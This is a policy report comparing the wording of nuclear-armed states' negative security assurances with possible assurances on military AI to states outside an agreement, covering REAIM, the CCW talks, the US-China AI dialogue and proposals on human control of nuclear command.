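# Conditional security assurances on military AI to states outside an agreement

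## What a security assurance is, and which military AI agreements exist

A security assurance is one state's promise about how it will use force, or refrain from using it, towards another. The history of such assurances mostly concerns nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s, states without nuclear weapons have asked nuclear-armed states for assurances in return for not acquiring them, and the nuclear-armed states have responded with declarations, some more generous than others. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find targets, steer drones and advise commanders, and the few states that are well ahead in this could make similar promises about AI. This report considers promises made to a state that has stayed out of an agreement on military AI, which hold only on conditions tied to that agreement.

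### Assurances and alliance guarantees

In a negative assurance, a state promises not to use, or threaten to use, a given means of force against the recipient. In a positive assurance, it promises to help the recipient if someone else attacks or threatens it with that means. Both apply only to the means in question. A state that has promised never to use nuclear weapons against its neighbour could invade with tanks without breaking that promise, although it would be breaking the UN Charter. The promised help can also be limited. The positive nuclear assurances given by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council mainly commit them to take the matter to the Council, where each has a veto.

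An alliance guarantee goes further than either. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, whatever weapon the attacker used. Each member owes assistance, though it judges for itself what assistance is necessary. Allies back this up with joint planning, exercises and often troops on each other's soil, none of which the recipient of an assurance normally gets. An ally has to believe that its protector will fight a war for its sake, while the recipient of a negative assurance has to believe only that the giver will leave one weapon unused. Even that can be hard to believe, because the giver is usually the state the recipient fears.

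### Three directions of promise

Nuclear assurances mostly go to members of an agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) kept their nuclear weapons and nearly every other state renounced them. The five have since given assurances to the members that renounced nuclear weapons, and some of the five make compliance with the treaty a condition. These assurances are part of what a state gets for joining, but they are in separate declarations rather than the treaty itself, which many of the recipients regard as a defect. In 2024 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a draft resolution on concluding "effective international arrangements" to assure non-nuclear states. Reaching Critical Will, a project that tracks disarmament diplomacy, gives the result as 117 in favour, none against and 64 abstaining,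 which is more than a third of those voting.

States outside an agreement can also make promises to its members. The states of a region sometimes agree to keep nuclear weapons out of it, as Latin American governments did in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco. Nuclear-armed states do not join the zone, but they can ratify a protocol to the treaty in which they promise not to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members.

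In the remaining direction, from members to outsiders, a state inside an agreement on military AI would promise something to a state that never joined. This arrangement is stranger than the other two because the recipient has signed nothing for the promise to reward. If the giver wants something in return, it has to name it, and the obvious condition is that the recipient refrain from whatever the agreement restricts. Nuclear affairs offer a precedent, since China's pledge covers every non-nuclear state, treaty member or not. As of late November 2026, no state is publicly known to have given an assurance of this kind on military AI. The closest thing to one is a proposal that the arms-control specialist Simon Cleobury made in 2023.

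A party is a state that has accepted an agreement, and an outside state is one that has not. An AI-capable state, which may be either, can use advanced AI for military ends in ways most other states cannot match. Abstention is an outside state's choice not to acquire or use the military AI that the agreement restricts, which is separate from its choice not to join. (In UN votes, to abstain has its ordinary meaning of voting neither yes nor no.) A holdout is an AI-capable state that has neither joined the agreement nor given an assurance.

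An assurance tied to an agreement requires at least one party strong enough in AI for its promise to be worth having. The agreement must also contain a rule clear enough that others could tell whether an outside state was following it. No existing military AI agreement meets both requirements.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The US government published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have since endorsed it. These states pledge to review AI weapons for compliance with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test their systems, and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The declaration is not a treaty, so "party" has no legal meaning here, and a state that withdraws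 its endorsement breaks no treaty obligation.

The declaration passes the first test because the United States has endorsed it, but it fails the second. Its measures concern how the endorsing states build and run their own systems, and it bans no class of weapon that an outside state could decline to build. The measures also apply regardless of whom the endorsing states are fighting. An outside state can infer little more than that any system they use against it ought to have been tested.

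The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, around 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the declaration on 5 February 2026, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

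The signatories accepted 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also agreed to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets a government share as little as it likes. This text also has no legal force, and signing it does not make a state a party in the treaty sense. Yet Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than before. Several delegates also blamed the state of relations between Washington and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones observing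 them.

The two strongest AI powers, the United States and China, are not among the 35 states on the A Coruña list. This differs from the usual picture of security assurances, in which strong states are inside an agreement and weaker states outside it worry about how they will be treated. The 35 could promise restraint towards all other states, and the promise might be meaningful coming from France or Britain, but a small state worried about American or Chinese systems would gain nothing from it.

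### The UN votes and the weapons convention

Autonomous weapons are the only part of military AI for which governments have come close to drafting rules. Once a human activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The category only partly overlaps with military AI. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, some autonomous weapons use no AI, and a remotely piloted drone may leave every targeting decision to its operator. An assurance built on rules for autonomous weapons would therefore omit many military uses of AI, such as cyber operations and software that recommends targets for a human to approve.

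On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution urging negotiations on such rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same total and the same five opponents. Both outlets attribute the vote to the General Assembly, but it took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December, so the tally could still change. It probably won't change much, given that the Assembly adopted the previous year's resolution, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous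 weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions.

A resolution of this sort is a recommendation, so no state is a party to it or "outside" it, and a yes vote does not commit a government to any particular conduct with its own weapons. The votes do give a fair indication of which states would resist binding rules, though this varies with the question. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to adopt a broader text on AI in the military domain, which set up informal exchanges in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China was not among them or the five states that abstained.

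A demand for human control over nuclear command systems, including those that integrate AI, received less support on the same day, with 118 votes to 9 and 44 abstentions. Britain and France joined the United States and Russia in voting no, so four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty opposed it. Britain, France and the United States had committed themselves to human control in a joint paper in 2022, so a no vote did not necessarily mean rejecting the principle. A government may accept a restraint it has worded itself but refuse the same restraint when others draft it, which is relevant to any promise about AI.

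The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the forum where a resolution could become law. States adopted it in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A state becomes a party by ratifying the convention, then accepts protocols one by one, and only the protocols it has accepted bind it. A state can therefore be outside because it never joined the convention or because it joined but declined the protocol in question. Article 7 covers a state outside the convention that accepts and applies its terms during a conflict.

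The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Roughly a third of UN members are outside it, including Iran and North Korea, and an outside state may still pose a threat. According to Hürriyet Daily News, North Korea was boasting of a new AI-enabled torpedo system the week before the parties met in November.

The parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A group of governmental experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had left its legal nature open. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of the year. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that seven states, including Brazil and Austria, proposed at least starting negotiations. The United States had suggested in October a five-year process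 towards a non-binding outcome, according to Excélsior, while the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the work done in one year.

The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* reports that about 100 states favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's Swiss president, some delegations would not accept "negotiate" in the mandate, and the parties settled on "develop" (other reports have "elaborate"). The experts now have two years to work out an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu,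 the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding text "is still open". She is right, but this is about the least that such a conference could have agreed on.

The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. This makes the big military powers comfortable inside the convention, but it may also lead to a weak text on autonomous weapons. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, favouring a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

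If the two years produce a protocol with clear prohibitions, and an AI-capable state accepts it, the CCW would meet both tests, and that state's promise to outside states could refer to those prohibitions. Some observers quoted by The News International would prefer a separate process without the consensus rule. That could produce a stronger treaty sooner, but the United States, Russia and Israel would very likely stay out of it. The treaty's members would then need assurances from strong states outside it, like those that nuclear-armed states give to a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

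### The US-China dialogue

The remaining candidate has only two participants, the United States and China. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. Apart from the name they nearly match, though the American statement puts the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese one "in" November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

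In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China had begun the dialogue and were setting up the channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him directly in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

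Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided the possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A hotline is suitable for accidents, but for deliberate attacks a promise not to carry them out would be more useful, and neither government has announced one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

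The arrangement between the United States and China leaves every other state outside, and "party" has no legal meaning in it, since the two governments have announced only a series of meetings and a means of contact. In one respect it is the most promising of the candidates, because it includes both leading AI powers, while the Political Declaration and the A Coruña text do not. But it does not restrict any weapon or its use. If Washington and Beijing wanted to promise restraint to third states on the condition that those states abstain, they would first have to specify what those states must abstain from.

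## How nuclear-armed states word their assurances

A government that wants to promise restraint in return for restraint must specify whom the promise covers, what the recipient must do and when it lapses. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have been writing such promises since 1978, often as one long sentence. The sentence names the recipients and may add a condition they must meet, exceptions for certain kinds of war, and a right to revise the promise later. Small changes in wording have brought countries under protection or left them without it.

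### The statements of 1978

All five states made declarations in 1978, mostly at the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. The earliest 1978 declaration in the compilation *Security Assurances* is the Soviet one of 26 May. The Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons against states that renounced making or acquiring them and had none on their territory. Recipients did not have to join the NPT, but the condition about territory excluded West Germany and the other NATO members that hosted American nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Negative Security Assurances (NSAs)*, the United States had rejected a similar formula in the 1960s because it feared that Moscow could then threaten West Germany unless the American weapons left.

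The American and British declarations withdrew protection from a recipient that attacked the giver or its allies in association or alliance with a nuclear-armed state, regardless of where weapons were stationed. Poland, a Warsaw Pact member, had no nuclear weapons and belonged to the NPT, but the American promise would no longer have covered it if it had joined a Soviet attack on West Germany. Each superpower had written a text that suited its own alliance and left gaps in protection for the other's. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that US officials tentatively agreed on their formula after hearing that key allies had not objected to the idea.

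A state qualified for the American promise if it had joined the NPT or made "any comparable internationally binding commitment" not to acquire nuclear explosives. It could therefore qualify without joining the treaty. Colombia was in this position until it joined the NPT in 1986, because it had belonged to the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone since 1972. The British text had "and" where the American one had "or", which read literally would have required both commitments, but Britain probably meant the same as the United States.

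France and China were themselves outside the NPT until 1992. In 1978 France offered only to negotiate assurances with nuclear-free zones. Four years later it promised not to use nuclear weapons against any state that had none and had pledged not to seek them. It made an exception for aggression against France, or a country France was committed to defend, in association or alliance with a nuclear-armed state. China said in 1978 that it was ready to promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries, and in 1982 it made that promise unconditionally.

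In these years, the Soviet, American, French and Chinese assurances were fairly generous to states outside the treaty. All four covered at least some countries that had never joined, because a state could qualify for protection by renouncing nuclear weapons, and joining the treaty was only one way to show that it had.

### The common wording of 1995

On 5 and 6 April 1995, shortly before a conference to decide whether to extend the NPT, the five states issued new statements. Four of them used almost the same sentence. The French version, circulated by France's UN ambassador, Merimee, in his *Letter dated 6 April 1995 from the Permanent Representative of France*, calls the French, American, Russian and British assurances "practically identical".

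The four promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states that were parties to the NPT. The promise lapsed only if such a state, in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state, carried out or sustained an invasion or other attack on the state that made the promise, its territory, its troops, its allies or any state to which it had a security commitment. A non-nuclear state that invaded an American ally on its own would keep its protection, and so would an ally of Russia that stayed at peace. The American text of 1978 was harsher because it also withdrew protection from an attacker that was "allied to a nuclear-weapon State", even if the nuclear-weapon state took no part in the attack.

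The exception grew in another respect. The American and British texts of 1978 had applied it to attacks on the giver and its allies. The 1995 wording added states to which the giver has a "security commitment", a phrase France had used in 1982, and so covers partners that have no formal alliance with the giver. None of the four governments defined "sustained" or "association" in its statement. A country that let a nuclear-armed neighbour's bombers refuel at its airfields might be sustaining an attack, and the giver would decide whether it was.

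Russia could read the exceptions in its security assurance as covering Ukraine. The *Letter dated 6 April 1995 from the Permanent Representative*, which Lavrov sent to the UN when he was Russia's ambassador there, makes an exception for attacks on Russian territory. Russia now claims several Ukrainian regions as its own, so it can describe a Ukrainian advance in Donetsk as an attack on Russia. Ukraine also fights with American, British and French weapons, which Moscow could describe as association with nuclear-weapon states.

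A 1993 Russian text, included in the conference background paper *Developments with Regard to Effective International Arrangements to Assure Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (United Nations, 1995), expressly excluded states that attacked "with the support of" a nuclear-weapon state. The common wording of 1995 dropped that phrase. Russia adopted similar language in November 2024, when it revised its nuclear doctrine to treat aggression by a non-nuclear state, with a nuclear state's participation or support, as a joint attack. Russia has not publicly withdrawn its 1995 promise, but the promise offers Ukraine little reassurance.

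The four also narrowed the list of recipients. The United States dropped its phrase about comparable commitments, and France replaced "pledged not to seek them" with membership of the NPT. France explained that NPT members had made a formal non-proliferation commitment and so should naturally be the ones to benefit. Brazil, which bound itself under the Latin American treaty in 1994 but did not join the NPT until 1998, would have met the American condition of 1978 but not that of 1995. It lost little in practice, since all five nuclear powers had separately promised to respect the nuclear-weapon-free zone created by the Latin American treaty. Russia's change extended its promise to NATO members that hosted American weapons and withdrew it from countries that had renounced nuclear weapons outside the NPT.

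The change affected few states, since 175 had already joined the NPT, as the British statement noted. But the promise now depended on joining the treaty rather than on abstaining from nuclear weapons. The non-aligned countries wanted an unconditional assurance. According to the United Nations paper, the United States, Britain and France had replied that only states that had renounced the nuclear option should receive an assurance. That argument supports requiring abstention, but it does not explain why a state that abstains without joining should receive no assurance.

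The 1995 statements also included positive assurances, the first that France and China had given. Britain said that, besides acting in the Security Council, it would be prepared to respond to a victim's request for technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian help.

### China's promise without conditions

China used its own wording instead of the common sentence. In the statement Li sent to the UN with his *Letter dated 6 April 1995 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It also promised never, in any situation, to use or threaten to use them against a nuclear-free zone or a country without nuclear weapons.

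China's no-first-use pledge covers every country, including the United States. Its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states adds protection only after another country has used them first. If the United States struck China with nuclear weapons from bases in Japan, the no-first-use pledge would no longer restrain China, but the promise to non-nuclear states would still forbid nuclear retaliation against Japan. The 1995 assurances of the other four nuclear-weapon states allow retaliation in such a case if the non-nuclear ally has helped to carry out or sustain the attack.

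China's statement adds that the commitment "naturally applies" to NPT members and to states with comparable binding commitments. This reads more easily as an illustration than as a limit, because the preceding sentence covers non-nuclear-weapon states in general. On that reading, the commitment also protects a country that has signed no such agreement, as long as it has no nuclear weapons.

China also promises not to threaten non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons, while the wording shared by the other four does not mention threats. Its positive assurance covers any non-nuclear state under nuclear attack and commits China to seek Security Council sanctions against the attacker. China has since urged the other four to move towards its position. The *Statement by the Chinese Delegation on the Issue of Negative Security Assurances* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, May 2025) called the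 issue "low-hanging fruit" for nuclear disarmament.

### Compliance as a condition

The United States revised its promise in the Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010. It pledged not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that were party to the NPT and "in compliance with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations". The new wording dropped the alliance exception. According to NTI, it also changed the policy on chemical and biological attacks, for which Washington had previously kept open the option of a nuclear response. A compliant state that fought alongside Russia or used chemical weapons would now still be protected from American nuclear weapons, though not from conventional ones.

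The 2010 text was less welcome to states in dispute with nuclear inspectors, but its compliance condition was not new. *Clinton Issues Pledge to NPT Non-Nuclear Weapon States* (1995), a US government bulletin, shows that President Clinton's declaration came with an introductory statement that NPT parties "must be in compliance" to receive any of the treaty's benefits. The 2010 review moved this condition from the introduction into the promise. Robert Gates, then Defense Secretary, made clear that Iran and North Korea were not covered. The 2018 and 2022 reviews kept the sentence, and American diplomats repeated its substance at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2023.

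Britain and France also set compliance conditions, and these differ from the American one and from each other in how easily a state can fail them. The British statement of 1995 withheld the assurance from any beneficiary in "material breach" of its non-proliferation obligations under the NPT. In treaty law, a material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A late report to inspectors would not qualify, but it might count against a state under the American wording, which has no such threshold. When President Hollande restated the French assurance in February 2015, he limited it to states that respect their international obligations on weapons of mass destruction. These include chemical and biological weapons, so a state that has met all its nuclear obligations could still lose the French assurance over a nerve-gas programme. Hollande did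 not repeat the alliance exception, and it is unclear whether France still considers it in force.

None of these texts appoints anyone to decide whether a state has met the conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities and reports what it finds, but each state that gives an assurance decides for itself what a finding means for its promise. Iran belongs to the NPT and has no nuclear weapons, but Washington disputes its compliance, so the American assurance gave it no clear protection during the conflict of 2026. Tayyaba Khurshid, in the Lowy Institute's *The nuclear pledge that costs nothing* (2026), notes claims that Washington was considering using nuclear weapons against Iran, an idea President Trump scoffed at when reporters asked him. A promise about military AI would depend even more on the giver's judgement, because no agency inspects military AI.

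### Rights of revision and military AI

None of the five 1995 statements reserved a right to change the assurance. The United States added such a reservation in 2010, just after giving up the option of a nuclear response to biological attack by protected states. It reserved the right to adjust the assurance if the spread of biological weapons, and its own ability to counter them, made this necessary. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review extended the reservation to "non-nuclear strategic attack technologies". The 2022 review repeated the assurance without the reservation.

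Britain has made similar changes but kept its review clause. Its 2010 defence review dropped the alliance exception and reserved a right to review the assurance if the threat from chemical or biological weapons required it. The Integrated Review of March 2021, a statement of foreign and defence policy, added "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact" to weapons of mass destruction as grounds for review. It did not name any such technologies, and there is no public record of Britain using the clause.

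Military AI is an emerging technology, so whether it could trigger the British clause depends on "comparable impact". Software that recommends targets, or a drone that finds its own way to a tank, mostly makes conventional attacks faster or more accurate, and it would be hard to compare either to a nerve agent. A swarm of thousands of autonomous drones sent against a city, or an AI-run cyber operation that cuts off a country's power and water for weeks, is a better candidate. If AI helped someone design a pathogen, Britain could rely on the older reference to biological weapons instead.

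Britain's entire nuclear force is on submarines, so an AI system that could find them underwater might worry the British government more than any drone swarm. But such a system would kill no one by itself, and on an ordinary reading it has no "impact" comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. The American clause of 2018 would have fit this case better, because the review counted attacks on nuclear forces and their command systems as strategic attacks. If that clause had survived, an AI-enabled attack on American warning satellites would have been an obvious reason to use it.

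An exception at least specifies which conduct will lose a recipient its protection, but a revision clause need not. Under the British wording, the threat could come from anyone, so a country that has never bought an autonomous weapon could lose its assurance because of what another state has built. The clause allows only a review, which helps recipients because the promise stands until Britain announces a change. However, the text does not require Britain to give notice before the change takes effect.

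Khurshid, writing for the Lowy Institute, argues that the United States, Britain and France prefer unilateral statements because they can revise them whenever doctrine shifts. A declaration without a revision clause may be no harder to change than one with it, depending on whether the declaration is legally binding. Governments also disagree about whether the Security Council resolution that took note of the 1995 statements is legally binding.

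### India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan

The NPT recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and could now join only as non-nuclear states, which would mean dismantling their arsenals (Israel neither confirms nor denies having one). They therefore fail the membership test that the United States, Britain, France and Russia apply, and would also fail any genuine test of whether a state has abstained from nuclear weapons.

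Their position under China's promise is less clear. They are not "nuclear-weapon States" under the NPT, as the Security Council told India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests. But it would be strange to treat them as non-nuclear for this purpose, and China has little reason to. They can still rely on China's no-first-use pledge, which is not limited to particular states. Pakistan has brought a resolution on assurances for non-nuclear states to the General Assembly every year since 1990, according to NTI, although it could not benefit from such assurances itself.

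The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non Proliferation Treaty Heading Toward Its Twilight Years* notes that only two other countries remain outside the treaty, South Sudan and nuclear-armed North Korea. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has no nuclear weapons, which in effect makes it the only non-member that abstains from them. China's pledge covers it, but the general declarations of the other four do not.

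The nuclear precedents are a limited guide to AI. When four nuclear-armed states narrowed their promises to NPT members, they excluded few states that had forgone nuclear weapons, and almost all of those have since joined the treaty. If only a few dozen governments accepted an agreement on military AI, the same membership clause would leave most of the world unprotected.

### The 2026 review conference and American nuclear guidance

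The NPT's members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, most recently in New York in April and May 2026. Early in the conference, a draft outcome document contained fairly strong language on legally binding negative assurances. By the fourth revision, this language had been weakened or cut, along with references to no first use, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that on 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, announced that there was no consensus even on the weaker, eight-page draft.

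Assurances do not seem to have caused the conference's collapse. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) says it was "apparently" due to American insistence on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme. The conference also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). It left the five national declarations unchanged, and another debate on assurances at the Conference on Disarmament in June made no progress.

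Two months later, news came that the Pentagon was rewriting its nuclear employment guidance, the instructions on which nuclear options the armed forces should prepare. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the revision will give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes, and possibly less to some missions of the long-range strategic forces. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference in Omaha on 5 August that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises. The guidance was still unfinished when the association wrote on 24 August.

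As reported, the changes to American employment guidance leave the formal assurance to non-nuclear states that comply with their obligations as it was in 2022. The assurance is part of declaratory policy, which is what a state says publicly about when it would use a weapon, while employment guidance governs its plans. The reported changes concern the kinds of strike available to a president, and the officials mainly discussed adversaries with nuclear weapons, which the assurance never covered.

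However, the promise would restrain a president more than it used to if smaller, more usable options were available. A president whose only options are enormous is unlikely to use them against a small non-nuclear country, with or without the promise. Recipients might therefore reasonably want it repeated, as it was in the posture reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022. If the current review produces a public document, it should include the sentence about compliant NPT members. Leaving that sentence out would be a much clearer change than anything reported in August.

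The table gives each state's latest full wording, with later restatements where they matter. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly reaffirmed their existing assurances without rewriting them.

| State and text | Promise | Recipients | Condition | Exceptions | Right to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | No use or threat of use | Non-nuclear NPT members | Compliance with nuclear non-proliferation obligations | None stated | None stated; earlier clauses in 2010 and 2018 |
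| Britain, 2021 | No use or threat of use | Non-nuclear NPT members | No material breach of non-proliferation obligations | None stated | Yes, for chemical and biological threats and emerging technologies of comparable impact |
| France, 1995, restated 2015 | No use | Non-nuclear NPT members | Since 2015, respect for obligations on all weapons of mass destruction | Attack in alliance or association with a nuclear-weapon state; not repeated in 2015 | None stated |
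| Russia, 1995 | No use | Non-nuclear NPT members | None beyond membership | Attack in alliance or association with a nuclear-weapon state; the 2024 doctrine refers to "participation or support" | None stated |
| China, 1995 | No first use against anyone; no use or threat of use against recipients | All non-nuclear states and nuclear-weapon-free zones | None beyond having no nuclear weapons | None | None stated |

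## What an assurance about military AI could promise

Every nuclear assurance concerns one act, the use of a nuclear weapon, and a country attacked with one would know at once. Governments have no such obvious act to renounce with AI. Similar software can sort satellite images, steer a missile or summarise reports for a general, and the damage from an attack shows little trace of it. A government drafting an AI assurance can make promises about how it will make decisions or about what it will do to the recipient. Simon Cleobury's 2023 proposal concerns how governments make decisions.

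### Cleobury's proposal

Cleobury, head of arms control and disarmament at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, set out his plan in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, a paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He thought a treaty on military AI was unlikely soon, because the major military powers do not want limits on their weapons and because AI is harder to verify than a physical weapon. He looked for something governments could do faster and modelled his plan on the nuclear assurances.

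The five permanent members of the Security Council would first each declare that they will never use AI in the command, control and communications of their nuclear weapons. The Council would then endorse these declarations in a resolution modelled on its resolutions 984 (1995) and 1887 (2009) on nuclear assurances. The resolution would also call on the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT to make similar declarations, which Cleobury expects to be harder to obtain. It would call on all states to declare that they will never use AI in deciding whether to use force, and that humans will always be responsible for such decisions.

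The leaders of the five could instead, or as well, put the promise in a joint statement, like the one on preventing nuclear war that they issued in January 2022. Cleobury acknowledges that states can ignore a resolution, that a call to act is weaker than a signed obligation, and that the Council's agreement is a big "if".

His "negative AI assurance" covers only how a government makes decisions, so a government could keep the promise in full and still bomb its neighbour, provided that people made the decision. The promise would still be worth having because it lowers the chance that a malfunction starts a war, but it would not protect a small state from a deliberate drone campaign. The proposal also isn't aimed at states outside an agreement, since it involves no AI treaty. The resolution would call on all states to make their own declarations, but the five powers' promises would not depend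 on whether they did. To turn the proposal into an assurance tied to an agreement, the parties would have to address it to outside states and make it conditional on those states' abstention.

The first step also covers more than the decision to launch, because nuclear command, control and communications includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast amounts of data. Some of that work may lie outside nuclear command in the strict sense. Even so, the United States could hardly promise today to keep AI out of the whole system.

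### Existing pledges on human control of nuclear weapons

The pledges governments have made are narrower. In their joint paper of 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. This allows AI in a warning system as long as people stay involved. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover the information behind that decision.

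The omission matters because AI can shape a decision without making it. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, points out that the officials who brief a leader would still use AI to gather material quickly, and that people tend to trust such systems too much. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would still meet the 2024 statement's standard of human control. The brief therefore recommends using a second, independent information source wherever AI helps to detect threats, and physically separating the launch command from the systems that support decisions. It also proposes that the five powers issue a declaration covering decision support and that the Security Council endorse it, much as Cleobury had suggested.

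Neither pledge is publicly known to have lapsed, but governments have not built on them. Shortly before Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were seeking an agreement on human control over nuclear decisions. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and the leaders' declaration does not confirm its report. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. The new dialogue may take up the subject, though Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, judged that Trump's trip had produced few tangible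 results.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. That is plausible because no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so a government gives up little by promising to prevent that. For the same reason, a state outside the agreement learns little from the promise about how the government making it will treat that state.

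### Promises about conduct

An outside state would get more from a promise about what the giver will do to it. The closest parallel to nuclear assurances is a promise not to use autonomous weapons against the recipient. The giver could still keep such weapons and use them against others. It could also use software that recommends targets against the recipient, even if an officer spends only a few seconds approving each one.

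Another possible promise is to spare certain targets from AI-enabled attack. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University propose such limits for the United States and China, though neither government has officially endorsed them. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson would still allow AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure, but only humans could have the authority to start them. Jiang wants a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, plus protections for energy, finance and healthcare. The Future of Life Institute brief would rule out all cyberattacks on nuclear command and crisis communications, including those ordered by humans. All these ideas come from discussions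 among nuclear-armed powers. Most outside states have no nuclear forces, so they would benefit mainly from the protection of power grids and hospitals.

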